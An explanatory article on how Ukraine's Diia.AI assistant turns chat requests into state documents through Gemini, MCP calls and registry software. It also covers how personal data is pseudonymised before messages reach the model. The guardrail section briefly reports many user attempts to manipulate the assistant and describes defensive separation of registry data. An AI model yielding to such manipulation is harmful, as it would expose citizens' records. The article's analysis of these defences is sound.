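# How the Diia.AI agent delivers Ukrainian state services through chat

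## The Diia app, the Diia portal and the state registries before September 2025

Diia.AI is an AI chat assistant that the Ukrainian government runs inside Diia, its digital service for dealing with the state. Users type what they need in ordinary words, and for a few services the assistant can have the document issued or the payment set up within the conversation. According to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, the services available in May 2026 were all in open beta, a public test of an unfinished product. The assistant could issue income certificates on the Diia website, and in the phone app it could provide payment links for traffic fines and residence extracts (official proof of a registered address) for adults and children.

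### The app and the portal

Diia consists of a phone app and a web portal. Its name is the Ukrainian word for "action" and also short for "the state and I". The Ministry of Digital Transformation owns Diia, and a state enterprise of the same name builds and maintains it.

The app launched on 6 February 2020 to hold digital documents. Diia's press kit for the launch, *Дія — у дії!*, lists two of them, a driving licence and a vehicle registration certificate. The portal began as a place to file applications, and it had 27 services by 3 April 2020, according to the President of Ukraine's *One can now become an entrepreneur online in 10 minutes* (2020). Its form for registering as a sole trader had 12 lines, down from 58. Users also had a personal account on the portal that showed them information from five state registers.

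Legally, the Diia app and portal are one system, and Diia's summary of the December 2019 cabinet regulation describes the app as a way to use the portal from a phone or tablet. In practice, their services overlap but are not identical, and some reached the portal first while others started in the app. The residence extract for adults came to the portal in 2022 and to the app later, while the one for children was in the app first and reached the portal in March 2023. Even a frequent Diia user might not know which one had the service they wanted.

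The Diia app has over 24 million users and the portal has nearly 7 million, according to ministry statistics in *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app* (2026), by the news outlet RazomUA. RazomUA compares the app figure with an adult population of 30 to 35 million and concludes that every second adult has Diia, but its numbers imply more than two thirds. A survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, backed by the United Nations development agency, found lower use. In 2025, 59% of Ukrainians used government e-services, up from 55% a year earlier, and 38% used none (UNDP, 2026). Some of the 24 million presumably have the app but rarely open it.

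A ministry official told the news site Komersant Ukrainian, for *More than 37 million requests in a year* (2025), that people had used the portal more than 37 million times in 2024, and that the residence extract was among its three most popular services at the start of 2025. The state budgeted 736.5 million hryvnias for the portal that year. Sources differ on how many services Diia offers. Digital State UA reports "70+" public services and 33 digital documents in *Diia Reaches 23 Million Users*, while Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, reports over 150 services in a case study written partly with AI. Neither explains how it counts them.

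### How a user proves their identity

Diia shows people their own tax, address and family records, so it must first verify their identity. When the app was new, it relied on BankID, which verifies people through their banks. The ministry later added a login that uses the chip in a Ukrainian ID card. According to the Ukrainian News Agency's *Digital Transformation Ministry Launches Electronic Signature In Diia*, the user scans a code on the back of the card, holds the card against the phone so the phone can read the chip by short-range radio (NFC), and then passes a face scan, which checks that the camera is facing a living person, not a photograph.

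The ministry introduced Diia.Signature at the same time. This is an electronic signature on the user's phone that has the same legal force as a handwritten one and can also be used to log in to other state websites. The Donetsk Regional State Administration's *How to Log In to the Web Portal of the Pension Fund* (2025) describes the login procedure as of August 2025. The website displays a QR code on one device. The user scans it with the Diia app on another, confirms the request, passes a face check and enters the signature's password to complete the login.

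The ministry has since made the signature harder to create. Face checks had become a weaker safeguard as deepfakes improved, and a fraudster with remote control of someone's phone might pass them using photographs and stolen data. A new signature therefore requires a physical document with a chip, held within a few centimetres of the phone, as hi-tech.ua's *For have Diya.Signature you will need passport with an NFC chip* explains. By June 2026, users had to scan the document, read its chip, pass the face check and choose a six-digit PIN, according to SUD.UA's *How to Create a Diia Signature* (2026). They could then sign with the PIN alone.

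### State registries and the exchange between them

A state registry is an official government database, such as one of taxpayers, residents or traffic offences. Ukraine has over 400 of them, many outdated, according to Digital Watch's *Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation introduces new government services platform*. Different bodies run them. The State Tax Service keeps the register of individual taxpayers, the Ministry of Justice keeps records of births and marriages, and the State Migration Service keeps registered addresses in an information system.

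Mstyslav Banik, who headed the development of electronic services at the ministry, called Diia a "gateway" to these databases in Ukrinform's *Personal data of Diia gov't e-services app users inaccessible to third parties*. He said that once the app has identified the user, it sends a request to the registries, and the data stays in those registries and on the user's own device, never on Diia's servers. The ministry repeated this when a member of parliament reported that an archive with data on over 20 million Ukrainians was in circulation. Perepechko reports in *There were no leaks from "Diia"* that officials called the files a fake assembled from older commercial leaks. They added that anyone can check Diia's code for hidden databases, because the ministry published it in March 2024. The published code lets outsiders check what the developers wrote, but it is weaker evidence of what runs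 on the servers, and for that the public still depends on the ministry's word.

The requests travel over a system called Trembita, which is based on X-Road, the platform Estonia uses for the same purpose. Diia's *System of Electronic Interaction of State Electronic Information Resources* describes a design with no central data store or intermediate node. Diia's system sends a message directly to the system of the body that holds the record, and that body's data goes only to institutions with the legal power to see it. Trembita signs and encrypts the data in transit and keeps a log of events. Each body still owns its data.

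Trembita went into full operation on 4 January 2020. Burba and Rudenko (2025), two experts at Estonia's e-Governance Academy, report in their presentation *Trembita* that the system handled about 80 million transactions in 2020, 5.3 billion in 2024, and 3.4 billion in the first four months of 2025. Diia is by far the largest recipient, with 64.7% of the data that institutions received through Trembita in the first quarter of 2025. The next largest, a verification platform at the Ministry of Finance, received 5.7%. The taxpayer register was the second-largest supplier of data, with 25.1%.

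A transaction is one exchange of messages, and a single service can need many. Burba and Rudenko use an average of 73 per service, so the 5.3 billion transactions of 2024 would amount to roughly 73 million services. They also count 181 databases on the system by the end of April 2025. If that figure is comparable with the country's 400 or so registries, more than half were still unconnected, and no assistant could fetch records from them through Diia.

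The law pushes in the same direction as the technology. A 2021 act on public electronic registers bars the state from asking people for information that its registers already hold, as the Verkhovna Rada's *Ruslan Stefanchuk signed the Law of Ukraine "On Public Electronic Registers"* (2021) puts it. (The Verkhovna Rada is the parliament, and Stefanchuk its chair.)

### An ordinary service: the residence extract

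The Eastern Europe Foundation's *Child's residence register extract* (2023) describes how a parent could get proof of a child's registered address on the Diia portal. The parent logged in, opened the Services section, found the menu item for certificates and extracts, chose the residence register extract and picked the version for a child. The parent then entered the series and number of the child's birth certificate in a form.

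The work then passed to other systems. The State Migration Service of Ukraine's *Extract from the register of the territorial community will be formed* (2022) explains that the Service's own information system produces the extract and that the data travels over Trembita. The extract gives the person's details, the address and the date of registration or the date it ended. It also has a unique QR code, which an official can scan to compare the contents with the Migration Service's records. This check should reveal a forged copy.

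An adult ordering their own extract in the app had even less to do. The State Migration Service of Ukraine's *"Certificate of registration" is no longer needed* lists three steps: open Services, find the residence extract under certificates and extracts, and tap to order it. Processing took a few minutes, and the user had 24 hours to download a PDF. People with no record in the register could not get an extract. Extracts were also only as current as the register. In June 2022 the portal was issuing them from data as of 23 February, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion.

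The income certificate, which states a person's recorded income and the tax withheld from it, followed the same pattern. The user logged in to the portal, chose the certificate, entered the period to cover, waited for a notice and downloaded the file from their account, according to the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *Довідка про доходи*. The data came from the taxpayer register, under the Tax Service's electronic seal. About 381,500 people applied for the certificate through the portal between January and mid-April 2025, according to the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025).

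In both cases, ordinary software quickly did nearly all the work. To start the process, the user only had to know the document's official name, find it in the menu and type in a detail or two.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text until it can continue a text plausibly, a word or part of a word at a time. With enough training, it can interpret a request in almost any wording, even with spelling mistakes, and write a fluent reply. But a language model on its own has no access to anyone's records, so if someone asks it what they earned last year, it may give a wrong figure.

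When a user says they need a residence extract, a chatbot that only answers questions can at best describe the menu path correctly or link to the right page. The user still has to order the extract. An agent is connected to other software through which it can take actions, so the same message can start the order and get the user the document.

The OECD policy database's entry on *Diia.AI* (2026), which Ukraine's national contact point submitted, presents the assistant as something that acts on requests, whereas a chatbot only responds to them. Apolitical makes the same distinction. The difference depends on which systems the developers have connected the language model to and what they permit it to do there. It has little to do with how capable the model is, since the same model can be used in either kind of product. Diia had a head start because its services and links to the registries already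 existed.

### The problem, and the plan of May 2025

According to Apolitical, even once services were online, people still had to find the right one, work out whether it applied to them and complete each step alone, which was hardest for older people and those with little confidence in digital tools. The regulation behind the Diia portal provides for sorting services by life situation and for a search that matches parts of words. Such a search compares letters, so someone whose home has been shelled may describe what happened clearly and still find nothing if they do not know that the compensation programme is called eVidnovlennia ("eRecovery").

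The number of people failing in this way is unknown. Apolitical gives no figure, and the 38% in the survey who used no e-services may have had other reasons. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine, the state auditor, examined the ministry's work from 2022 to mid-2024 and found that there were no approved methods for assessing service quality, which made progress hard to track. The explanation is plausible, but the ministry had no agreed measure for testing it or any solution.

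Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, gave a rather different reason when he announced the assistant at DOU Day, a technology conference, in May 2025. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025) records his argument that AI had changed what consumers expect, and that people now wondered how to use anything unlike ChatGPT or Gemini. He concluded that "we need to transform Diia into an AI product". His argument is as much about keeping up with fashion as about helping people who get lost in menus, and a product could achieve one of these aims without the other.

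Fedorov planned a beta test on the portal for June 2025. The assistant would help people obtain a service or certificate, tell them whether they needed a particular certificate abroad, and find the nearest administrative service centre, an office where Ukrainians deal with the state in person. He gave no dates for the more ambitious functions. The assistant was to send certificates itself, eventually conduct a whole service from start to finish, and recognise which service a situation called for. In Fedorov's example, a user writes that a rocket has hit their house, and the assistant identifies the compensation programme, asks for photographs and sends an application to the commission. Voice requests were to follow later.

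Diia.AI did not open in June as planned. Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025) confirms that it opened on the portal in September. At launch, it could already issue one document in the chat, the income certificate.

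## September 2025: from a chat message to an income certificate

### The launch on 1 September

Fedorov and his team presented Diia.AI to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on 1 September 2025, and the public could use it the same day. *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (President of Ukraine, 2025) quotes Fedorov promising the income certificate "starting today". Less than an hour later, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal* (Kyrychenko, 2025) reported that the assistant was running.

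The link to the chat sat above the portal's search bar. Users opened it, logged in and wrote a request, according to dev.ua's *Say 'Hello' to 'Diia.AI'*. The assistant dealt only with public services, and the Diia team warned that it would not help anyone name a cat or cook tom yam soup. It could explain the services on the portal, suggest one for a situation such as a damaged home, and order the income certificate. The team promised five more services in the near future, but progress on the portal was slower. When the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine added voice to the portal's chat in July 2026, the income certificate was still the only document among the example requests in its *Just say your request* (2026).

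Launching the agent on the portal first kept traffic down. In *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025), Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, said the portal had 6 million users a year and the app more than 22 million. He called the move to the app the biggest challenge because the system would have to handle far more traffic and stay secure.

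### Who built it and who paid

Apolitical names the ministry, the state enterprise Diia, the Ukrainian IT company Kitsoft and Google as the builders. Google supplied the language model and the cloud it runs on. Kitsoft connected the model to the portal's services and, according to its *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations*, also made the assistant's interface on the portal. It is unclear how the ministry and the state enterprise split the rest of the work.

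The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) credits two foreign aid programmes, UK DIGIT and EGAP, with supporting the project. British development aid funds UK DIGIT, and the Eurasia Foundation runs it. EGAP is a Swiss-Ukrainian programme run by the East Europe Foundation. Its experts contributed to the service, according to the foundation's *AI Assistant on the Diia Portal* (2025), so at least some of the Swiss support was expert work. Neither announcement gives a sum, so it is hard to tell how much the aid programmes paid, how much came from the Ukrainian budget, and what Google charges for the model.

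The fullest technical account comes from Kitsoft and is partly a sales pitch, in which the company's technology chief recommends its platform to other states. Digital State UA published the article, *Diia.AI*, as the work of the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine, but the IT Ukraine Association published almost the same text under the same title on 22 December 2025 and credited it to Kitsoft. Kitsoft is also careless with some details. In the December article, it reported that the World Record Book had recognised Diia.AI as the first national assistant of its kind, but on a later page it credited Guinness World Records instead.

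The ministry's statements support the outline of Kitsoft's account, including the claim that registry data is kept from the language model. Kitsoft is the main source on how the assistant works internally. The code the ministry published in March 2024 doesn't cover this, because it predates the assistant by a year and a half.

### Login and consent

The process starts with ordinary software, which the user uses to log in to the portal and, according to Kitsoft, consent to the interaction. Kitsoft does not give the consent wording, so it is unclear whether users learn at this point that a version of their message will go to Google's cloud.

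The login identifies the user before the conversation begins, so the language model never has to. If Diia takes the identity from the login alone, typing someone else's name into the chat should not produce that person's certificate. Kitsoft's description fits this design but does not explicitly state that the identity comes only from the login.

### What the language model does with the message

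The user now types "I need an income certificate". Before the text reaches the model, a filter called a guardrail blocks it if it is harmful or suspicious, and software inside Diia removes personal data. Kitsoft gives "the user wants to open a business" as an example of the request that remains.

The language model interprets the request, a task that ordinary software does badly. One person may type the document's official name, while another may write that the bank wants proof of what they earned this year. The model has to recognise both messages as requests for the same certificate. It also has to distinguish a request for the certificate from a question about it, because someone who asks what an income certificate is for may not want one.

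The model needs one more detail, the period that the certificate should cover. Fedorov's example request in his launch article, *Diia.AI*, leaves it out. In the Diia.AI case study in the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government*, the user specifies the period and receives the document within minutes. If the first message gives no dates, the assistant presumably asks for them or shows a choice, but neither Kitsoft nor the ministry explains this or mentions whether the user has to confirm the order before it goes through.

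Fedorov warns that identical questions may get different answers, because the model writes a new reply each time. This matters less when someone orders a certificate than when they ask for advice, because differently worded replies can still lead to the same certificate if the model chooses the same service and dates each time.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash and Vertex AI

In 2025 Diia.AI used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to both the ministry and Fedorov's launch article. Flash is the faster and cheaper line of Google's Gemini models. The ministry runs it on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for organisations using AI models in their own products.

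Fedorov calls the arrangement hybrid. The systems that handle personal records run on the state's own premises, inside what he calls Diia's secure perimeter, while the language model runs in Google's cloud. Diia cleans each request before sending it to Google, which sends back the model's output.

Fedorov also writes that the team fine-tuned the model on material from Diia and its sister sites for business and education. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. In *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk summary, Ovcharenko describes a different technique, where the system looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them. The team may have used both, or Fedorov may have used "fine-tuned" loosely. Ordering the income certificate does not depend much on either technique, because a short description of the service can give the model what it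 needs to place the order.

No later version of the model has been publicly confirmed. In *A global case study from Google* (March 2026), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine mentioned "Gemini Flash" without a version number, and when it announced the app launch in May, it wrote only "Gemini". The OECD's entry on *Diia.AI* still named Gemini 2.0 Flash after an update in April 2026, but much of it follows Fedorov's launch article almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of which model was running by then.

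Diia.AI will have to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash when Google retires it, if it has not done so already. Google Cloud permanently deactivates models after their retirement date, and requests to them then return an error. Its list of the latest stable models already included Gemini 3.5 Flash, released on 19 May 2026. A new model may handle requests differently, so results from 2025 may not hold for the current assistant.

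### The call through MCP

To order a certificate, the language model must write an instruction that other software can carry out. For this, Diia.AI uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to tell a language model which actions other software offers and what information each action requires.

According to Kitsoft, MCP describes which services are available, which parameters the assistant has to provide, and what result the system should return. A parameter is a detail that the software needs before it can act, such as a date. Kitsoft has not published the descriptions that Diia.AI uses. The one below is invented, as an illustration of what a description of the income certificate might contain:

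```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY (not taken from Diia.AI)

Service:      order_income_certificate
Description:  Orders an official certificate of the user's
              recorded income and the tax withheld from it.
              Use when the user wants the document itself,
              not when they only ask what it is for.
Parameters:   start_month   (required)
              end_month     (required)
Result:       "accepted", or "rejected" with a reason
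```

The model receives this description along with the user's request. Suppose the user wants a certificate for the first half of 2025. The model matches the request to the service, sets January as the first month and June as the last, and writes a short instruction with the service's name and the two months. Ordinary software then reads the instruction and passes it on, but can reject it if it lacks a month or names a service that does not exist.

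The invented description has no field for a name or a tax number, and the result contains no income figures. A real description could look the same, since the login identifies the person whose certificate Diia should order. This design would also fit Kitsoft's claim that the model works only with requests that contain no personal data.

The assistant can carry out only the services on its list. If changing a registered address is not listed, the model can write about it but has no service to call to make the change. To add a service, developers have to connect and describe it. Kitsoft's article gives registering a private entrepreneur as an example of an action through MCP, but the ministry's announcements do not list this among the services people can complete in the chat. The example probably shows what Kitsoft thinks the technology could do.

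### Liquio starts the procedure

The instruction goes to Liquio, the low-code Kitsoft platform that runs the portal's services, including those for new parents and entrepreneurs. On a low-code platform, developers assemble each service largely from ready-made parts instead of programming it from scratch.

Each service in Liquio has a defined structure and a fixed sequence of steps. A person can start the sequence by submitting a web form. For Diia.AI, Kitsoft built an interface, which it calls a service layer, that lets the assistant start a service too. Kitsoft says it could do this quickly and without rebuilding government systems because the services already shared a standard architecture.

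Once the instruction arrives, Liquio, which is ordinary software, creates an application for the certificate and follows the steps that developers set in advance for that service. The language model only recognises the request and starts the process. This part of Diia.AI is more modest than Fedorov's launch article suggests, since he writes there of AI agents that independently build action plans and carry out every stage of a task.

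### The taxpayer register supplies the figures

Kitsoft does not say which registry supplies the income data. The portal's ordinary certificate draws on Ukraine's taxpayer register, the State Register of Individuals – Taxpayers. Users order the same certificate through the chat, so its data almost certainly comes from the same register. The request probably travels over Trembita, as the portal's other registry requests do.

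Ovcharenko lists old and complicated registries among the hardest problems in building Diia.AI. The team could avoid much of this problem with income certificates, because the portal issued them before the assistant existed and so was already connected to the tax data.

Some official descriptions don't make clear which part of the system does what at this point. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* says that "the AI agent automatically fills in the data". Apolitical likewise writes that the assistant connects to government databases and retrieves the citizen's information. Both statements can be true of Diia.AI as a whole, but they are misleading about the language model. Kitsoft says that the Diia system generates the document and that all personal data stays inside that system. Fedorov says that the cloud model does not receive data from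 the registries. So ordinary software in Diia, not Gemini, searches the register and fills in the certificate.

This division limits the damage a language model can do. Someone could be denied a loan or a benefit because of an invented income figure on an official document. If the system works as Kitsoft describes, Gemini never writes that figure. It could still misread the request, and the user would then get a genuine certificate, with figures that match the register, for the wrong months.

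### Delivery to the account and email

Ordinary software also puts the certificate in the user's personal account on the portal and sends the user an email. Fedorov describes this email as a notification that the certificate is ready, while Kitsoft and, in a later account, the ministry say that the certificate itself also arrives by email. The system may have changed after the launch, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

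In either case, the user does not receive the certificate in the language model's reply. Kitsoft says the assistant notifies users of the result, which requires only confirmation that the order succeeded.

If Liquio runs the same procedure for chat requests as for ordinary ones, the certificate requested through chat should carry the Tax Service's electronic seal like the ordinary one, although the launch announcements do not mention a seal.

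### The chat and the web form compared

The web form for the income certificate remained short. The table compares the form's steps, as listed in a tax office brochure on Diia, with those in the chat.

| Step | Web form | Chat | What does the work in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | The user logs in to the portal | The user logs in and consents to the interaction | Ordinary software |
| Find the service | The user chooses "Income certificate" from the services | The user describes what they need | Language model |
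| Give the period | The user enters it in the form | The user states it in the conversation | Probably the language model, which turns words into dates |
| Start the procedure | The user submits the form | The assistant sends an instruction through MCP | The model writes the instruction and ordinary software carries it out |
| Get the data and make the document | The Diia system uses data from the taxpayer register | The same | Ordinary software |
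| Receive the certificate | The user waits for a notice, then downloads the file from the account | The file arrives in the account, with an email | Ordinary software |

The chat changes how people find the service and enter the period. The rest is nearly the same, so the certificate should take about as long to produce either way. Someone who knows the document's name and where to find it saves perhaps a few clicks, and typing a sentence may take longer than choosing from a menu. The chat helps more when someone knows only that the bank has asked for proof of income.

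On the day of release, a quarter of all income certificate requests came through the chat, according to the ministry's March 2026 account. Curiosity and publicity probably explain part of that share.

People could also get the same information without Diia, either on the Tax Service's website or at a tax office. On the website, the user creates a request, selects the period and signs electronically. The office requires an identity document and a paper application. Both of Diia's routes take much less effort than the office visit, and most of that saving existed before the portal had a language model.

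### Why the team began with the most requested services

According to the ministry's October 2025 summary of an interview with Ovcharenko, twenty services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia, so the team planned to start with the ten most popular. Apolitical reports that the team redesigned each of these services around how a person might naturally ask for it.

The distribution of requests supports this approach. If Diia has about 150 services, the top 20 receive an average of 3.5% of requests each, while the other 130 share the remaining 30%, or about 0.23% each. Connecting a typical top-20 service would therefore help with about 15 times as many requests as connecting a typical one from the rest. The ministry has given figures from "more than 150" to "over 200" services, and a higher count would make the difference larger.

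The income certificate seems to be among the top 20 services. At the rate of the 381,500 applications made between January and mid-April 2025, a full year would bring about 1.3 million. That is roughly 3.5% of the 37 million requests the portal received in 2024, or about the average for a top-20 service. The comparison is rough because demand for the certificate may vary over the year, and Ovcharenko's 70% may include requests in the app.

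The residence extract was also among the most requested services, so popularity alone does not explain why the income certificate came first. The certificate has other advantages for a first attempt, though the team has not cited them publicly. The user supplies only a period, and the data comes from one register. The service reads the state's records without changing them, so the user can correct a mistaken order by ordering again. Registering a business or applying for compensation would require more information from the user, and a mistake could be much harder to undo.

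## How personal data is kept from the language model

People who write to the state often give personal details that nobody asked for. Someone ordering an income certificate may type their full name and tax number out of habit, because paper forms usually ask for both. Diia already identifies them from the login, but it needs a model in Google's cloud to interpret the message. According to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, Ukraine's European partners and security experts most feared that Ukrainians' personal data would enter a language model and stay there permanently. Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister of digital transformation in May 2026, said the product could not have launched without a way to prevent this.

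### Government servers, Google's cloud and the gateway

The registries and the Diia software that processes personal records are on the government side. Gemini runs in Google's cloud, and Diia reaches it through servers in the European Union (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, Reuters, 2026). The government side and Gemini are separated by what the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine calls a gateway, a secure barrier between the user and the model.

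Registry data, such as the income figures on a certificate, is the easier kind of personal data to protect, because ordinary software handles it and, according to Ukraine's entry in the OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), it does not go to the cloud.

The user's message is harder to protect because it has to be sent to the model. Diia has to remove whatever identifies the person and leave enough for the model to interpret the request.

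### One message through the four stages

Apolitical describes a four-stage process in which Diia replaces identifying details, such as a name or number, with neutral placeholder codes and restores the details afterwards. The table shows how an invented message would pass through these stages. The placeholders are also invented because the ministry has not shown real ones.

| Stage | Where it happens | Text |
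|---|---|---|
| The user writes a message | Diia | I am Ivan Petrenko, tax number 1234567890. My bank wants an income certificate for January to June 2026. |
| 1. Diia replaces the identifying details | Gateway | I am PERSON-1, tax number NUMBER-1. My bank wants an income certificate for January to June 2026. |
| 2. Gemini handles the neutral text | Google's cloud | Request: income certificate, January to June 2026. Reply: PERSON-1, your certificate for tax number NUMBER-1 is on order. |
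| 3. The answer returns | From Google's cloud to the gateway | PERSON-1, your certificate for tax number NUMBER-1 is on order. |
| 4. Diia restores the details | Government side | Ivan Petrenko, your certificate for tax number 1234567890 is on order. |

For the last stage to work, Diia has to keep a list showing that PERSON-1 is Ivan Petrenko and NUMBER-1 is his tax number. The list stays on the government side. Numbered placeholders also let the model tell people apart, such as when a mother asks about a document for one of her two children.

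Diia can only replace the personal details it finds in the first stage. A Ukrainian tax number is fairly easy to find because it always has ten digits. Finding it is important because those digits encode the holder's date of birth and sex.

Names are harder to detect than numbers, partly because their endings change in Ukrainian, so "of Ivan Petrenko" becomes "Ivana Petrenka". Many surnames are also ordinary words, such as Koval (blacksmith) and Moroz (frost), and people typing on a phone may leave out the capital letters. Developers usually apply fixed rules to find numbers, but find names with a trained model that relies on context and makes mistakes. In its public descriptions, the ministry does not explain which methods Diia uses.

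### Removal, placeholders or codes

The GovTech Alliance of Ukraine's article *Diia.AI*, the fullest technical account of the assistant, describes a slightly different method, the "complete removal" of personal data before a request reaches the model. Diia then adds the user's details to the answer locally. With true removal, the text would contain no placeholder such as PERSON-1, and Diia would take the name from the user's account instead of restoring what the user typed. This would be enough for an income certificate but would work less well for a message about several people.

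The article's examples of what remains, such as "the user wants to open a business", read like summaries. If Diia sends summaries to Gemini, other software has to interpret and summarize the original message first. The article mentions no such software, so the examples are probably simplified.

Borniakov said that intermediary software encrypts personal data on its way to the model and decodes it in the reply. A few days later, Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates* quoted the ministry's assurance that names and confidential information become "encrypted digital codes". The ministry compared the model to a courier who delivers a parcel without looking inside. The comparison is misleading because the model, unlike a courier, must read everything in the message except the hidden names and numbers.

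Encryption and placeholders also carry different risks. Anyone who obtained the key could recover an encrypted name from the text alone, whereas recovering the name behind a placeholder such as PERSON-1 requires Diia's list. If the software turned a name into the same code every time, the code would also link all of that person's messages, even those sent months apart. Officials may be using "encrypted" loosely to mean placeholders, which would reconcile most of these accounts.

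Other statements from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine vary in strength. In March 2026, it wrote that the AI had no access to "raw" personal data and worked only from "anonymized information". In May, it promised that personal data does not enter the "public" Gemini model, which could be true even if a private copy received it. Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant?* makes the strongest claim, that "no personal data is sent to Gemini". All these accounts are consistent with a system designed to keep names, addresses and document numbers from Google in readable form, but they differ on whether what Google receives still contains anything personal.

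### Anonymised or pseudonymised

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), removing identifying details can make data either pseudonymised or anonymous. Data is pseudonymised if nobody can link it to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. It is still personal data, because someone with the additional information can identify the person. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

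Diia has to keep the list that links PERSON-1 to Ivan Petrenko, so replacing names with placeholders is pseudonymisation. The message remains personal data for the ministry at every stage, and by the GDPR's standard the ministry would still need a legal basis for using the data and limits on how long it keeps them.

It is less clear whether the messages are personal data once Google receives them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered an EU banking agency that had replaced names with codes before passing people's written comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the writers. But the agency's duty to tell the writers who would receive their comments applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them. By the same reasoning, the ministry could argue that the messages it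 sends are anonymous to Google, provided the remaining text does not identify anyone, but it would still have to tell users where their messages go.

Ukraine is aligning its rules with the GDPR, but the GDPR is not Ukrainian law. Ukraine's data protection act defines "depersonalisation" as removing information that directly or indirectly identifies a person. Fedorov probably had this term in mind when he told Google that citizens' data was "depersonalized and hidden from the model". Removing names and numbers may not meet this definition, because it includes indirect identification.

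"Pseudonymised" therefore describes Diia.AI's treatment of messages more accurately than "anonymised". The ministry's April 2026 recommendations on AI assistants and agents list pseudonymisation and anonymisation as separate options.

### What the model can still see

A guide for businesses on Diia's website defines personal data broadly, as any information that relates to a person, including their interests and health. Suppose a user writes: "I'm the only vet in our village. I lost a leg at the front in 2023, we're expecting twins, and I want a grant to reopen my clinic." The message has no name or identifying number to replace, but any neighbour would know who wrote it. Most of these details are relevant to the request, so a gateway that deleted them would leave the assistant with little information to work from.

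The ministry advises users to be specific, for example by writing that they are a veteran who wants to start a business, so that the agent can take their status into account. Being a veteran doesn't identify someone by itself, but each further detail narrows the group of people the user could be. These details accumulate over a conversation, because chat assistants generally send earlier messages to the model along with the new one.

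The ministry also asks users never to send bank card numbers, passport numbers or medical diagnoses. This precaution is sensible and does not prove that the gateway fails, but it would matter much less if the gateway caught everything. Diagnoses are probably the hardest of the three to catch, since people can describe an illness in many ways. Someone asking about disability benefits may also have to mention one.

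Deleting names may not stop someone determined to identify the writer. Zamroz and Morozov (2024), of Lviv Polytechnic National University, write that existing ways of anonymising online texts often fail against analysis by language models, especially with medical data. However, Google would have to choose to identify users this way. If Diia's servers forward the requests, Google also does not receive them from the user's own device or Google account. The remaining risk is small for a plain certificate request, but larger for someone who describes their life in detail to get advice.

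The ministry's accounts give no error rate for Ukrainian text, so it is unclear how often the gateway misses a name or number. The closest research, *I Need More Context and an English Translation* (Ilinykh and Szawerna, 2025), analysed the errors that three language models made when looking for personal information in Polish, English and Komi. Polish is related to Ukrainian, but a pilot study of other models cannot show how well Diia's software performs. Even a detector that caught 99% of identifying details would miss 10,000 of every million that users typed.

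Personal data is harder to keep from Gemini when an answer depends on it. Users can ask the assistant to check their insurance record, which counts towards a pension. Gemini can write a sentence with a gap in it, and Diia can fill in the number of years. But if the user asks whether that is enough to retire, either ordinary software on the government side has to compare the number with the legal requirement, or Gemini has to receive the number. Without a name attached, the number might count as "anonymized information" in the ministry's terms, but it would still have come from a registry. The ministry has not explained how Diia.AI handles such questions.

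The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the ministry designed Diia.AI to keep direct identifiers and registry records away from Gemini. That is a real protection, but it is too strong to say that the model sees no personal data.

### The guardrail

The guardrail blocks suspicious messages, and the gateway changes the rest. Apolitical reports that the developers built protections against manipulation specifically for Ukrainian. A filter that works well in English may miss the same attempt in another language.

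Borniakov said that a very large share of the requests on the portal were attempts to make the assistant misbehave or reveal things it shouldn't, and that the team had to add another layer of protection. He said the attempts had since subsided somewhat, but did not say whether any had succeeded.

Keeping registry data away from the model also limits what a user can learn by tricking Gemini into ignoring its instructions. Gemini cannot reveal a stranger's income if it never received that figure. A manipulated model might still request data it should not have from Diia's software, so the software has to check every request against the identity of the person who logged in.

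### Storage, training and voice

In *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Transformation promises that the model processes requests without storing user data or using it for further training. The training promise matches Google Cloud's standard terms, which bar Google from training models on customers' data without their permission. The announcement does not quote the ministry's contract or explain whether Google keeps temporary logs.

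The promise to keep personal data from the language model does not cover the rest of the service. When the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine introduced voice on the portal in July 2026, it told users that their entire text history is saved so that they can return to it. That history presumably contains the original names and numbers, since it has to make sense to the user. The ministry did not say in the announcement when the history will be deleted or who can read it.

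Users can rate each answer and leave a comment, and according to the OECD's entry on *Diia.AI*, the team uses this feedback to fine-tune the assistant. To learn from a bad rating, developers would normally need to see the question and the answer. This would not break the promise about training if the promise means only that Google does not train its general models on Ukrainians' messages. But users could easily take it to mean that nobody trains anything on what they write. The ministry does not explain whether it removes personal details from rated conversations first.

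Voice mode uses technology from a second outside company, ElevenLabs, to produce spoken answers. Users can ask aloud about their insurance record or their business, and the assistant reads out the same answer that appears on the screen. Diia has already restored the personal details in that answer, so either the speech software runs on the government side or ElevenLabs receives those details. The announcement does not specify which. Voice mode starts only after the user confirms it in the settings.

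### Privacy notices and outside tests

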